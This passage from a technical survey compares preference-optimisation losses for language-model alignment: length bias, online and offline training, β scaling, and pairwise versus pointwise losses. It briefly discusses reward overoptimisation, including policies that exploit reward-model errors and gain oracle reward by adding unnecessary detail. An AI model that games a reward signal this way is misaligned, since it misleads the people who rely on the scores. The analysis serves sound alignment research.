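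The starting model had an average oracle reward of about −1, and Fisch and colleagues report sizable improvements at every level of bias. They plot the rewards of DPO and IPO at each level, and test the differences from distillation:

- When the longer summary won in 20% to 50% of pairs, all three versions of distillation beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). The ensemble was generally the best.
- At 60%, they report no significant lead for distillation.
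- At 70% and 80%, distillation from a single reward model scored highest and again beat both losses (p < 0.01).

The only level without a reported lead is the one closest to the 61% in the unselected data. DPO and IPO therefore seem to have kept up when the training pairs resembled the full dataset and fallen behind otherwise. Even the set with a 50% share is not neutral, because balancing the lengths hides part of what the oracle rewards.

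Length probably misled the policies because it predicted the labels so well. In the most skewed set, a rule that always picks the shorter summary would agree with about 80% of the labels. On the full relabelled data, it would agree with only about 39%, ignoring pairs of nearly equal length. Because the labels are consistent, a policy could in principle fit all of them without adopting this rule. But the policy also has to summarize posts outside its training data, and it has only 30,000 pairs from which to learn what makes a summary good.

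The policy had to extrapolate from a small sample, so it mattered which pairs the sample contained. The earlier theorem that sampling doesn't affect DPO's target under Bradley-Terry preferences therefore doesn't apply here.

Tuning β for DPO and τ for IPO helped to limit the damage. The best values of both were larger when more of the shorter summaries won. Larger values keep the policy closer to the starting model, which is sensible when the training pairs are misleading. But a developer can only find the best values with validation data that represent the real task.

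The ensemble's success also depended on knowing what was wrong with the data. When the policy's training set favoured short summaries, the reward model that matched the policy best was often one whose own training subset favoured long ones. In the 20% set, the longer summary wins in only 6,000 pairs. A subset in which it wins 80% of the time can contain all of these pairs and at most 1,500 others, so it gives these pairs much more weight. An ensemble of different checkpoints of one reward model gave no improvement.

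The size of distillation's advantage is uncertain for two reasons. First, the error bars cover variation between test examples but not between training runs. Fisch and colleagues found in pilot studies that the random seed made little difference, but they did not check this for every method and setting. Second, they started all their reward models, apparently including the oracle, from PaLM 2-XS. It may be easier to train a reward model to imitate another model of the same kind than to imitate people.

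IPO also fails in the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, in which the policy can't represent the true rewards. With 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each of the other two pairs, both DPO and IPO ranked the best response last and produced policies worse than the starting policy. With ten comparisons of each pair, both losses raised the average reward. A shortage of informative pairs more likely explains the summarisation results, but replacing DPO's logistic loss with IPO's squared loss did not solve the problem in either case.

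A developer can also choose which pairs to label. Because new responses are cheap to generate and human labels are expensive, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) looks for the distribution of pairs that leads to the best final DPO policy for a fixed number of labels. Its analysis uses labels drawn at random from a Bradley-Terry model, so the data may contain cycles.

### A test without deliberate bias

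Fisch and colleagues also trained policies on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset without introducing any bias, and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the policies' answers. Gemini did not supply the training labels, so its comparisons do not measure a known true reward.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble distillation against the starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Single-model distillation against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
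| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble distillation against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Single-model distillation against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

Distillation from a single reward model tied exactly with DPO in the direct comparison. The ensemble led DPO by 2.8 points, which would be less than one standard error in a test with 1,000 prompts. The test did not include IPO. These results are consistent with those on TL;DR, where distillation had no reported lead on the most representative set of pairs.

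### Exact labels on old pairs, approximate labels on new ones

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, studied where preference pairs should come from. They trained a gold model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons and used it to relabel four datasets, which covered summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers and chatbot conversations. They then trained policies with 770 million parameters on the IPO loss, both offline and online. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly, so its labels matched the gold model exactly. Online training drew new pairs from the current policy and labelled them with a smaller preference model trained on the relabelled pairs, so its labels only approximated the gold model's.

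This gold model takes two responses together and gives the probability that one is better. The order of the responses affected its output, so Tang and colleagues ran it in both orders and labelled the pair by the sign of the difference, which makes the labels deterministic. But the model doesn't score each response separately, so its labels could form a cycle among three responses to the same prompt.

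Quality was the share of 2,048 prompts on which the gold model favoured the policy's response over a fixed baseline's. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Online training used a single set of hyperparameters, while the offline results came from several learning rates, values of β and training lengths.

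In both kinds of training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises it, the true reward at first grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then declines beyond some point. In offline training on exact labels, the decline must come from what the policy infers about responses outside the data, or from the optimisation itself. The usual explanation, that the policy exploits errors in a learned reward model, does not apply there because there are no such errors.

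Better coverage did not close the gap between offline and online training. Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. This helped little on most datasets, although on chatbot conversations the policy came much closer to the online result. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, and slight shuffling did little harm. Pairs seem to be most useful while the policy still writes responses like the ones in them.

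When the model learned only to imitate the winner of each pair, training on shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. The sensitivity to order may therefore come from the part of the IPO loss that lowers the probability of rejected responses.

### Evidence that training missed the target

In another test, Tang and colleagues used the gold model to label pairs of responses from the final online policies. These responses were much better than those in the original data, but a policy trained on them with offline IPO was only slightly better than the starting model.

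IPO's target should have been far better than that. By the earlier equation for online IPO, if online training converges to a policy, that policy is also IPO's offline target for pairs drawn from it, provided β is the same. Offline training should therefore reproduce the online policy. This prediction is only approximate here, because the smaller preference model labelled the online run and the run may not have converged. Even so, the offline result was much closer to the starting model than to the online policy.

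Tang and colleagues suggest that the theory fails because it assumes the data cover every possible response. The online policy's responses differ so much from the starting model's that comparing two of them may provide little useful information at the start of training. Results improved when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

Other measurements also indicate that training stopped far from the target. Although the labels were exact, the offline policies had a positive margin on only 60% to 70% of the training pairs, so these runs did not find a policy that fits every label, if one exists. Separate preference models of the same size reached 70% to 90%.

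Higher accuracy on the training pairs did not lead to better responses either. The online policies classified fewer than half of the pairs correctly but wrote better answers. Among the offline policies, accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated. The preferred responses became less likely in every run, especially in offline training.

None of the policies could rank its own samples much better than chance. A policy at IPO's offline target would rank them correctly if the gold model's preferences were strongly transitive. Tang and colleagues conclude that all their policies were probably far from optimal. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

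### Several losses under the same gold model

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang and colleagues used a similar gold model with 11 billion parameters to compare DPO, IPO, SLiC and three other losses on summarisation. They don't state how they turned the model's output into labels. Because the model compares responses in pairs, its preferences could again form cycles in principle.

All six losses reached similar best win rates at similar distances from the starting model. They did so at different values of β, about 1 for IPO (0.5 in the notation used here) and about 10 for most of the others. A comparison at one shared β could therefore make one loss look better only because the value suited it. With 256 evaluation prompts, each win rate had a standard error of about three percentage points, so the experiment could have missed modest differences between the losses.

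Together with the TL;DR results, this suggests that the choice between DPO and IPO matters less than the choice of pairs, if the developer can tune each loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports that DPO, IPO and SLiC all deteriorate with too much optimisation, in models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters.

### What an oracle leaves out about people

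A reward model that scores each response separately ranks every set of answers, whether or not people's preferences are transitive. Experiments that take all their labels from such a model therefore can't show how often human preferences are transitive. If the higher score always wins, the labels also hide disagreement. With several human votes per pair, some pairs would have split votes, which would give DPO's margins on those pairs finite targets, so these experiments may exaggerate DPO's tendency to overfit.

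These experiments also build the oracle's faults into their measure of quality. The oracle that Fisch and colleagues trained favoured longer summaries, as reward models trained on human comparisons often do. A policy that raises its reward by adding unnecessary detail counts as improved, even if readers would disagree.

This problem can grow during training, as the policy's responses become less like the oracle's training text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which uses a frozen gold model and trains policies with online DPO, warns that a judge that agrees with the labels on a fixed set of stories may still be unreliable on the policy's later responses. It adds that the effect of a judge's errors depends on which pairs it mislabels as well as how many, because different pairs contribute different gradients.

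Failures under an oracle are more likely than successes to carry over to human data. If training with a loss produces the wrong policy from a skewed set of consistent labels, adding noise and disagreement is unlikely to help. Successes are harder to transfer because human preferences may be more complicated than a score that another neural network can learn.

*Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) fits DPO to deterministic synthetic choices. It uses the Bradley-Terry likelihood to fit those choices, not to model noise in human decisions, and notes that a finite set of synthetic comparisons does not identify a unique human utility function. To test whether human preferences are transitive, researchers would need repeated human votes on every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt.

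## Experiments comparing the losses at fixed and at tuned hyperparameters

In the oracle-labelled experiments, DPO and IPO performed similarly after researchers tuned the hyperparameters of each (the settings chosen before training, such as β and the learning rate). Many developers can't run that search, so they also need to know how the losses compare when the hyperparameters stay fixed.

Some experiments use the same hyperparameters for every loss, for example β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. This compares the losses only at those values, and their order may reverse at others. Other experiments search the same grid of values for every loss, which is fair only if the grid includes good values for all of them. Researchers also commonly search a separate grid for each loss and compare the best results. This shows what each loss can achieve with enough tuning, but a developer who can do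 only one training run also needs to know how far the score drops when the settings are slightly wrong.

### The same β is a different setting for each loss

How strongly each loss pushes the margin up depends on the margin's current size. The table shows the margin at which this push falls to half its initial strength and the margin at which it ends, for β = 0.1 and responses of 200 tokens. SimPO has no reference model, so its margin is the policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one, assuming this difference starts at zero and γ = 0.

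| Loss at β = 0.1 | Push falls to half | Push ends |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 2.5 | 5 |
| SLiC with a reference model | stays at full strength | 10 |
| DPO | 11 | never |
| IPO with log-probabilities averaged per token | 500 | 1,000 |
| SimPO | 2,200 | never |

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for DPO in the widely used TRL library, lists many of these losses as options in a single program with one β setting. For the hinge loss (SLiC), the manual defines β as the reciprocal of the margin. A developer who changes only the name of the loss therefore also changes the strength of the regularisation.

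The fourth row describes IPO when the program divides each response's log-probability by its length. The target of 5 then applies to the average token, so the total margin has to reach 1,000. To restore a total of 5, the developer would have to raise β from 0.1 to 20. The software version can also matter. According to Argilla's tutorial *RLHF and alternatives*, using IPO required the development version of TRL because of a discrepancy.

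Gorbatovski and colleagues searched a separate grid for each loss, usually with at least six values of β and three or four learning rates. They trained Llama and Mistral models on UltraFeedback, a smaller Llama model on TL;DR summaries, and Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics. The table lists the best β they found for four losses. ORPO here means only its preference term, with a β added.

| Loss | TL;DR, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
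|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| SimPO | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

IPO's best β was always smaller than DPO's, by a factor of 2 to 10. This is expected from the shapes of the two losses, because IPO's β has to be about 4.4 times smaller for both gradients to fall to half their initial size at the same margin.

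SimPO's β values are much larger mainly because it averages over tokens. If responses have 200 tokens, a β of 1 per token corresponds to 0.005 for the whole response, which is close to DPO's 0.003 on Llama 8B. The best value for a single loss also varies with the task, by a factor of 33 for DPO and 700 for ORPO.

IPO's best setting on Llama 8B, β = 0.001, has a target margin of 500, the same order of magnitude as the total margin of 1,000 that looked absurd above. At such small values of β, DPO and IPO become nearly the same loss. When the margin reaches 50, DPO at β = 0.003 still pushes it up with 93% of its initial force, and IPO at β = 0.001 with 90%. If both used β = 0.1, DPO would have 1.3% of its initial force left at that margin, while IPO would be pulling the margin back down with nine times its initial force.

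Tang and colleagues attribute the regularising effect of these losses to the shape of the convex function that defines them. That shape can only matter once training reaches the curved part of the function. On Llama 8B, the tuned losses start on a nearly straight part, where the learning rate and the number of steps are the main limits on how far the policy moves. This would explain why the choice between DPO and IPO makes so little difference after tuning. It also means that a good benchmark score at β = 0.003 is weak evidence that the policy reached the theoretical target for that β.

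Other settings have the same problem of scale. At the start of training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1,000 for IPO at β = 0.001 and 0.0015 for DPO at β = 0.003. Adam removes most of this difference by rescaling the gradients. But Gorbatovski and colleagues also capped the size of each gradient at 2 for every loss, which probably affected nearly every IPO step and far fewer DPO steps.

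### Averaging over tokens

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to change more for long responses. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* that this differs from supervised fine-tuning, where developers usually remove this effect of length by averaging the loss over tokens.

Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred response by 0.05 and lowers that of every token in the rejected response by the same amount. If both responses have 20 tokens, the margin is 2, and DPO at β = 0.1 gives the pair's gradient 90% of its initial weight. If both have 500 tokens, the margin is 50 and the weight falls to 1.3% of its initial value. The long pair has almost stopped contributing to training even though the model has changed by the same amount per token, so no single β suits both pairs.

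In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO respond to changes in hyperparameters when the test data differ from the training data. LN-DPO is their version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, and TRL offers a similar option as a separate loss. The three methods performed similarly at their best settings, but LN-DPO was more stable across settings than DPO and wrote shorter responses. The example above suggests that LN-DPO may be more stable because averaging lets one value of β work for both short and long responses.

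The division has a theoretical cost. As in Flex-DPO, the normaliser Z(x) no longer cancels, because LN-DPO in effect gives each response its own β. With exact Bradley-Terry preferences, its minimum multiplies the reference probability of each response by

exp(|y|·(r + c)/β),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the RLHF solution only if all responses have the same length. Otherwise a long response gains more than a short one with the same reward when r + c is positive, and loses more when it is negative. A developer who cares about final quality may accept this, but it makes LN-DPO a method with a different target, and its stability doesn't show that it reaches DPO's target more reliably.

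### Eight losses at their best settings

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses in their main experiment. They fine-tuned each base model on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, and then trained it for one pass over 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs, or about 480 steps with batches of 128 pairs. They don't say whether these pairs contain cycles, but there can be none if each prompt appears only once.

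Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the difference between the scores of the two responses. These are DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are pointwise. They include separate terms that push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down, whatever the difference between them. The ASFT loss, for example, is

−log σ(β·r_w) − log σ(−β·r_l),

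where r_w and r_l are the scores, in this case the log-odds of the average token probability.

Suppose β = 1 and the preferred and rejected responses have scores of 3 and 1. The order is already correct, but the ASFT loss is 1.36, mostly because the rejected response has a positive score. Lowering both scores by 2 reduces the loss to 0.63. A pairwise logistic loss is 0.13 before and after, because the difference between the scores hasn't changed.

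The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last two columns use the three best combinations of β and learning rate for each loss.

| Loss | Llama 3B, best | Llama 8B, best | Llama 8B, mean of top three | Llama 8B, standard deviation of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.4% | 26.8% | 26.2% | 0.73 |
| IPO | 11.2% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 1.00 |
| SimPO | 10.6% | 27.7% | 27.0% | 0.65 |
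| ORPO | 10.7% | 28.3% | 25.7% | 2.28 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4% | 23.2% | 22.5% | 0.56 |
| NCA | 10.3% | 23.2% | 22.5% | 0.63 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 0.39 |
| ASFT | 10.6% | 20.8% | 20.3% | 0.55 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, every method performs similarly to DPO or worse. On Llama 8B, IPO, SimPO and ORPO scored 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than DPO, but each score has an evaluation error of about 0.8 points, so "similarly" is fair. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. On Mistral, IPO led SimPO by 24.5% to 23.1% on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 15.9% to 22.3% on Arena-Hard.

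The gap between the pairwise and pointwise losses is larger. On Llama 8B, the weakest pairwise loss beat the strongest pointwise loss by 3.6 points. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise losses scored 19.0% to 21.5% and the pointwise losses 13.5% to 17.3%. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise loss on MT-Bench, where a different judge, Kimi K2.5, graded the answers. Of the 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, this division gave the largest difference on all these measures. The pattern was the same on Mistral.

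On Llama 3B, the two groups were close on both AlpacaEval 2 and TL;DR. For TL;DR, GPT-4o judged summaries of 500 posts. Seven losses won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87.2%. APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, scored highest. The standard error for a 91% win rate on 500 posts is about 1.3 percentage points.

Plotting the policy's quality against its KL divergence from the reference model gives similar results. On Llama 8B, pairwise losses reached higher win rates, although the confidence intervals overlapped, and on the two 3B tasks neither group was clearly ahead. At large β, policies trained with DPO stay very close to the reference model, while those trained with ORPO and ASFT move some distance away, because these two losses have no explicit term that keeps the policy near it.

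### Whether the search was fair

On Llama 8B, SimPO was run at only seven settings, because Gorbatovski and colleagues used a single learning rate for it, while DPO and IPO had 18 runs each and NCA had 36. A loss with more runs has more chances of a lucky score. If all the runs for a loss had the same true quality and an independent error of 0.8 points, the best of seven would overstate that quality by about 1.1 points, and the best of 36 by about 1.7. This advantage is too small to explain the gap between the groups, and it would have favoured NCA.

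The limits of the grids are a more serious concern, because several losses did best at the edge of the range tested and might have scored higher beyond it. On Llama 8B, DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate, and their scores fell as the rate decreased. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest rate, so a still lower one might have narrowed the gap. On Mistral, all four pairwise losses did best at the lowest rate. On mathematics, SimPO did best with a β of 20, the largest value tested.

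Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared the two kinds of loss in a way that depends less on such details. They took the formula another method uses to score a response and put it, unchanged, into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. They did this with two formulas, one from AlphaPO, a relative of SimPO, and the other from a version of DPO that reverses the direction of the KL divergence. The table gives average success rates on six mathematics benchmarks, where a program can check the answers without a judge.

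| Score formula | Qwen 7B, pairwise | Qwen 7B, pointwise | Qwen 14B, pairwise | Qwen 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPO | 29.5% | 29.2% | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| Opposite KL | 26.7% | 26.4% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

The pairwise form did better in all four comparisons, though on the 7B model the difference was about as large as the variation between rounds of sampling. Among the original eight losses, the pairwise and pointwise scores overlapped at 7B. At 14B the pairwise losses scored 31.5% to 32.8% and the pointwise ones 30.8% to 31.0%. That lead is small and does not hold on every benchmark, since Cal-DPO, a pointwise loss, had the highest score of the eight on GSM8K.

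These results are indirect evidence that likelihood displacement isn't the main limit on DPO's performance. Pairwise losses don't penalise a fall in both responses' probabilities, while pointwise losses directly penalise a low score for the preferred response. If displacement were the main limit, pointwise losses should have done better, but they did the same or worse. The evidence is indirect because the comparison ranks the finished models by the quality of their answers and doesn't measure how far each loss lowered the preferred responses' probabilities.

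### The explanation by prompt bias

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from prompt-specific bias, their term for differences between prompts in the average score of the responses. A pairwise loss does not depend on this average. A pointwise loss can be lowered by shifting it, which uses capacity that could have gone into ordering difficult pairs. The disadvantage should be greatest on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity for both jobs on an easy task and can do neither well on a very hard one.

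One experiment tested this on a small neural network. Each of the 2,000 prompts was a number between 0 and 1, with two responses whose quality was also a number. One version of the data added 0.9 to both responses' scores whenever the prompt was below 0.5. The response with the higher score was almost always preferred. These data cannot contain preference cycles, because each prompt has only one pair of responses.

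All the losses ordered new pairs equally well without the added bias. When the bias was added and the network had three hidden units, the pointwise losses removed more of the bias and ordered fewer pairs correctly than the other losses. The difference disappeared with more than four units and was within the margin of error with one. The experiment shows that the mechanism can occur even when every preference is consistent.

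It is less clear that the mechanism explains a difference of several points on AlpacaEval. The small experiment used β = 1 and scores of about the same size as β's effect, the conditions under which pairwise and pointwise losses differ most. NCA's best β on Llama 8B was 0.0003. At that value, if both responses' log-probabilities fall by 100, the NCA loss pushes their average back up about 6% as strongly as it pushes them apart. For Cal-DPO at its best β, the figure is 12%. The push on the average is therefore weak unless the log-probabilities move by several hundred.

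The results from the trained models partly support this explanation. On Llama 8B, a measure of the share of score variation that lies between prompts was higher for the pairwise losses, as predicted, but the results on the 3B tasks were mixed. The labels "easy", "intermediate" and "hard" also depend partly on the outcomes they are meant to explain. A stronger test would measure difficulty before training and use it to predict the size of the gap.

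### How defaults can decide the order

ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, which amounts to β = 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured how much tuning β helped when each loss already had its best learning rate. On Llama 8B, it raised ORPO's score by 3.5 points to 28.3%, above DPO. At β = 1, ORPO would have scored 24.8%, below DPO. On TL;DR, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, from about 44% to 87%, so someone who tested only the default would conclude that ASFT hardly works on that task.

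The training procedure can have as large an effect. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 8B on UltraFeedback alone, the original one-stage version of ORPO had a win rate of 14.8%, compared with 23.4% for DPO after separate fine-tuning. Fine-tuning first and then using only ORPO's preference term raised ORPO's win rate to 24.1%. Keeping the imitation term in the second stage, as developers often do to stop preferred responses from becoming less likely, lowered it to 13.4%. The imitation term was weighted at least as heavily as the preference term, so a smaller weight might do less harm.

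In another experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, then applied every loss to each resulting model, keeping the β and learning rate that had worked best for that loss with the full set. With about 10% of the data, or 21,000 conversations, all the losses reached at least 95% of the score they had reached with the full set. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did best. At 3%, ASFT, the weakest loss in the main comparison, overtook SimPO and ORPO.

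DPO and IPO both use a reference model, which may help when the starting model is weak. It's also possible that the other losses needed new hyperparameters. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the practical advice for a developer who reuses published hyperparameters is the same either way.

### Sensitivity to the settings

The loss that scores highest at its best setting may not be the easiest to use. ORPO had the highest score on Llama 8B, but its second and third best settings averaged only 24.4%, compared with 26.7% for SimPO, 26.5% for IPO and 25.8% for DPO. A developer who found the second or third best setting instead of the best would, on average, have done better with any of the other three pairwise losses.

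The top three runs still understate the risk because they leave out all the bad settings. They are also three of seven runs for SimPO but three of 18 for DPO, which makes SimPO's small spread more impressive. However, SimPO's runs all used one learning rate, close to a value already known to work with the same data and model size.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted the score of every run against the learning rate divided by β. A higher learning rate and a smaller β both let the policy move further, so the ratio roughly measures that distance. For each loss, the curve looked much the same for the 3B and 8B models, so a developer could tune on the smaller model first and start the larger one near the same ratio. Losses that use the reference model's probabilities were generally more stable and lost less quality at unfavourable ratios, though their best scores were no higher.

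Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral 7B with several values of β and graded the results on MT-Bench. DPO did fairly well only at β = 0.01. At other values its score dropped sharply, sometimes below the model's score before preference training. SimPO improved on the starting model when they varied either β or the margin γ.

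Both studies find that DPO's best β on Mistral is far below 0.1, with Gorbatovski and colleagues reporting 0.005. They disagree about which kind of loss is less sensitive to a bad choice of β. One possible reason is that Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β and the learning rate together, while Liao and colleagues present a sweep over β alone. A fixed learning rate may suit only a narrow range of β. An independent replication would be useful because Liao and colleagues also use DPO's fragility to motivate their own method, RMiPO, which adjusts γ automatically for each pair.

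They also report that the training curves and the validation results on similar data looked alike across settings, even where the MT-Bench scores differed sharply. A developer who chooses β by watching only the loss may therefore miss a bad setting. Win rates can also fall while the test loss improves, as noted earlier, so the only safe check is to grade new responses from the trained model.

With exact preference probabilities, doubling β in SimPO halves the lead at which the loss on a pair is smallest, so β affects where training converges. Liao and colleagues are therefore mistaken that β changes only the steepness of the logistic function, which is their reason for calling γ the more important setting. Their measurements suggest that γ has the larger practical effect on SimPO, and that may still be right.

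No single value works everywhere, even for γ. On Llama 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues kept γ at half of β, as the developers of SimPO recommend, and a search on Mistral confirmed that ratio. But on mathematics, the best ratio of γ to β was 0.8 for Qwen 7B and 0.05 for Qwen 14B, two models from the same family trained on the same data.

The learning rate may matter more than any of these. Lambert recalls in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that DPO caught on only after developers had worked out the right data and "surprisingly low learning rates". The best rates Gorbatovski and colleagues found for preference training were all between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, well below the 6 × 10⁻⁶ they used for fine-tuning. Those values apply when training updates the whole model. Hugging Face suggests about 10⁻⁵ for adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the rest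 of the model stays frozen.

The number of training steps was almost constant in the main comparison, at one pass through the data, so the comparison doesn't test which losses still perform well when training continues too long. In the summarisation experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, performance with the logistic losses peaked at about 2,000 steps, four times the length of the UltraFeedback runs, and then collapsed. Losses that look equally good after 480 steps could still differ in how soon a developer has to stop training.

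### Variation between training runs

Two runs with identical settings can produce different models because the order of the pairs and other random choices differ. Researchers need to know how large this variation is to tell whether one loss really beats another. This variation is separate from the spread across settings and from the uncertainty due to grading a limited number of prompts.

The mathematics results have standard deviations over four random seeds, usually between 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points. These seeds seem to control only how the finished model samples its answers, since the base models, which were not trained for this comparison, also have standard deviations (0.2 points for the smaller and 0.7 for the larger). The error ranges on AlpacaEval 2 likewise describe variation in the grading of one finished model. Only the small neural-network experiment repeated the training,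 with 1,000 seeds for each configuration.

IPO's 1.4-point lead over DPO on Llama 8B could therefore come from the loss, from the settings that the grid happened to include, or from luck in a single run. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of one point, researchers would need about eight runs of each loss to measure the difference to within one point. Each run in this comparison took three to six hours on eight A100 processors, so sixteen runs would use 16 to 32 processor-days, a small addition to the 651 processor-days that Gorbatovski and colleagues used for the whole project.
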